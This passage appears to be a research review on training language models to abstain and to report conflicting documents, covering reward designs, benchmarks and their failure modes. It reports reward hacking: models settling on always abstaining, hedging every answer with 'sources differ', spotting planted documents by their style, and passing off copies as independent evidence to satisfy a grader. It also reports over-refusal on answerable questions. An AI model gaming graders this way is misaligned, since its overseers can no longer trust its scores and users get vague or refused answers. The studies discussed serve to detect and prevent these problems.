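Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, rewarded a small model for abstaining. Their questions depend on dates, such as who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, when the actress had already divorced. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, first imitated a stronger model's reasoning and then practised with these rewards:

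- 1 point for "No Answer" when the question had no answer
- up to 2 points for answering an answerable question, depending on how closely the response matched the expected one
- 0 points for abstaining when there was an answer, or for answering when there was none
- 0.5 points for using the right format.

The trained model gave exactly the expected response to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for GPT-4o, a far larger model without this training. Reinforcement learning also taught the model to abstain correctly more often on the easier questions than imitation alone did, but it made the model answer many more of the harder questions that had no answer.

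How often the model abstained depended heavily on the share of training questions that had no answer. At 12.4%, it rarely abstained, and at 50%, it abstained every time.

The reward may explain both results. Suppose a model can't tell which questions have answers. Leaving aside the points for format, when 12.4% of questions are unanswerable, always abstaining earns 0.124 points on average, and always answering earns more as long as the model averages at least 0.15 out of 2 on the answerable ones. When 50% are unanswerable, always abstaining earns 0.5, and always answering earns more only if the model averages above 1 out of 2 on the answerable ones. A weak model can easily score below that early in training.

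Training rewarded the model for abstaining on date questions, but what it learned didn't carry over to other kinds of question. On SQuAD, a reading test, the original model abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions. After training on the easier date questions it abstained on 11, and after training on the harder ones it abstained on 1. The original model had abstained too often, though, since it also did so on 1,047 questions that had answers.

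Zhou and colleagues define unanswerable questions as ones whose context is contradictory or ambiguous, but the Anna Karina question is unanswerable because no spouse fits the dates. Their results are therefore better evidence about abstention than about how models handle conflicting evidence. They are still a reason to test any model that has been trained to report contradictions with documents unlike those in its training data.

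### Training on conflicting documents

Mishra and colleagues trained models more directly on conflicts, using imitation without rewards. Their 943 examples (81 set aside for validation) each contain a question and about seven documents. In its reasoning, the model had to judge whether each document supported an answer, then name the type of conflict, if any. It then wrote either an answer with citations or a fixed refusal, "CANNOT ANSWER, INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE".

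They tested four models on 736 new questions, before and after training. The table gives the results for the most detailed of three prompts. *Refusal F1* combines the share of the model's refusals that were right with the share of necessary refusals it made. The other score is the share of responses that suited the type of conflict, for example by summarising both sides of a debate.

| Model | Refusal F1 before | Refusal F1 after | Suitable response before | Suitable response after |
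|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The large gains are in refusal, which is the right response here only when the documents are insufficient. The training therefore improved how the models handle missing evidence more than how they handle conflicts. On conflicts, only Llama and Mistral made clear gains, because Mishra and colleagues treat differences below about 0.034 as noise. The model judges agreed only moderately with people on this score (0.41, where 1 is perfect), while people agreed with each other at 0.67.

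Prompting alone did much worse at getting models to refuse. When the researchers asked three of the untrained models to take notes on each document first, the models refused none of the 128 questions that they should have refused. Showing them worked examples led to between 32 and 85 refusals. Two of the models also did worse when trained on answers alone than when trained on answers and reasoning, at least with the shortest prompt. Training on the reasoning made their output about ten times longer.

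Telling the trained models the correct type of conflict raised their score for suitable responses by only 0.013. On the CONFLICTS benchmark, telling untrained models the cause of the conflict had added 24 points. The trained models may already have identified most conflicts correctly, or the judges may have been too inconsistent to detect an improvement.

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) also found that training on invented examples worked better than prompting. Its models had to notice when a user's new request conflicted with an earlier one. These are conflicting requirements rather than conflicting evidence, but the skill of comparing a new statement with an old one is similar.

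### Rewarding good use of evidence

Zhao and colleagues, in their work on search agents, trained a model to grade how an answer uses its sources. The grader, called a *reward model*, reads the question, the documents and the answer, and applies six checks in order:

1. The main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two of the cited documents support it.
3. Their evidence comes from at least two independent origins.
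4. The answer doesn't miss a conflict among the documents.
5. If there is a conflict, the answer attributes each side to its sources. If there is none, the answer claims neither more nor less than the sources support.
6. If there is a conflict, the answer weighs the sources' authority, dates and consistency.

An answer's score is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 gives a reward between 0 and 1.

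The researchers first applied the checks to 256 real answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had already passed a correctness test. Fifty-four of them reached the fourth check with a conflict among their documents. Of those, 32 didn't acknowledge the conflict, and only five passed every check. This is useful evidence of silent resolution in a product that people use, although it covers only one service.

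The researchers had to construct most of their training examples because so few real answers handle conflicts well. They added documents to real search results where necessary and rewrote the answers to pass or fail particular checks. After training on 17,477 such examples, a small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the right score to 83.9% of the answers in a separate test, up from 38.3%.

They then used this grader to train another model, Qwen3-8B, to write answers from fixed sets of documents. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was true. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, applied the same six checks to 512 answers from before training and 512 from after.

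| First check failed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2. Two supporting documents | 42 | 4 |
| 3. Independent origins | 123 | 172 |
| 4. Missed conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5. Attribution or scope | 53 | 123 |
| 6. Weighing the sources | 20 | 33 |
| None | 25 | 50 |

The average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, mostly because citations improved. The number of answers that missed a conflict went up because more answers reached the fourth check. Among the answers that reached it, the share that missed a conflict fell only from 39% to 35%. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, so this small fall is weak evidence that the training made the model report conflicts more often.

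The order of the checks may partly explain this. Early in training, the model could increase its reward most by adding citations. An answer that cites well but ignores a conflict still gets half the reward. And if one document in a file says Monday and another says Wednesday, neither date has two supporting documents, so even a perfect account of the disagreement would seem to fail the second check. A reward meant to encourage models to report conflicts would have to check for conflict first.

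### Learning to trust one side

Much of the training research on knowledge conflicts aims to make a model trust the right source rather than report the contradiction. *When to Trust Context* (2025) tests whether models still answer a question correctly when given a passage with a false answer. One question is what year a census recorded 35 people in the Iranian village of Lukhi. The true answer is 2006, but the altered passage has 1966. A model that replies "2006" gets full marks even if it doesn't tell the user that the passage is wrong.

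Other researchers train models to follow the document instead. They replace names in a text and reward answers that match the altered version, according to *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026). The paper's own method also alters public documents, but only so that a stronger model has to reason from the page instead of from memory when it writes training examples. Training on those examples, followed by reinforcement learning, raised accuracy from 17.5% to 32.9% on tasks whose documents were fictional or of unclear origin.

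Both skills are useful, since a model that summarises a contract should follow the contract, and one that answers a medical question should not be misled by a false web page. But a model can't resolve a disagreement between two documents by trusting the document, or answer a question about a ship it has never encountered by trusting its memory. Success at either skill is also weak evidence that the model will mention the conflict. Training a model to ignore false passages may even make it less likely to mention them, if the expected answers never do.

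### What can go wrong

*Blanket hedging* is the most obvious risk. If training rewards reporting conflicts and most of the training files contain a conflict, a model can do well by adding "sources differ" to everything. A small model can quickly settle on one response, as Zhou and colleagues' model did when it abstained every time after half its questions had no answer. Training therefore needs many consistent files and a penalty for reporting conflicts that don't exist.

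It also needs minor discrepancies that don't deserve a warning. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes 15 ways to add a contradiction to a text and grades them by severity. For the five mildest, the model should answer as usual. Without cases like these, a model could learn to report every rounding difference.

Under Zhao and colleagues' reward, an answer that misses a conflict earns 0.5, and one that invents a conflict should earn 0.67, because it fails the fifth check for claiming too little. If everything else in the answer is right, a model raises its expected reward by reporting a conflict whenever it assigns a real one a probability above 40%. A well-calibrated model would seldom assign a probability that high in files where conflicts are rare, but a model trained mostly on conflicting files might.

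A model can also learn to recognise *planted documents* by their style instead of comparing what they state. Zhao and colleagues found that a simple rule identified 90.5% of the planted documents in their first batch and never wrongly picked an original one. The rule selected documents with a date in a standard format, no leftover web-page clutter and fewer than 900 Chinese characters. A model trained on that batch could have learned to report a conflict whenever it saw a short, clean page, and would then have missed conflicts between ordinary pages.

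To prevent this, the researchers matched each planted document to the layout of the pages around it, placed it at a random position and added the same number of documents to every file, including files that didn't need a conflict. The rule then found nothing. A trained model might still pick up subtler signs, so naturally occurring contradictions make a better final test.

The third risk is that the model learns to score well with the grader without giving better answers. Zhou and colleagues saw hints of this when they changed their reward to favour answers close in meaning to the expected one. Accuracy on the easier questions fell, perhaps because plausible wrong answers were earning points. With contradictions, a model could learn to write "accounts vary" if the grader only checks whether the answer acknowledges disagreement.

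Zhao and colleagues included a way to detect inflated scores. When all the support for a claim comes from a single origin, no honest answer can get past the third check. If answers to such questions score higher, either the grader has made a mistake or the model has learned to present copies as independent evidence. Using a different model for the final grading also helps, but Gemini applied the same six checks, so an answer that satisfied them without informing the reader could have passed both graders.

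When researchers plant a contradiction, they know exactly what they changed, so a program can do some of the grading. For the ship, it could require the response to give both Monday and Wednesday and attribute each to the right source. For the consistent copy of the file, it could deduct points for mentioning a second day. The answer "accounts vary" would earn nothing on the contradictory file, and could lose points on the consistent one if the program also penalised vague claims of disagreement.
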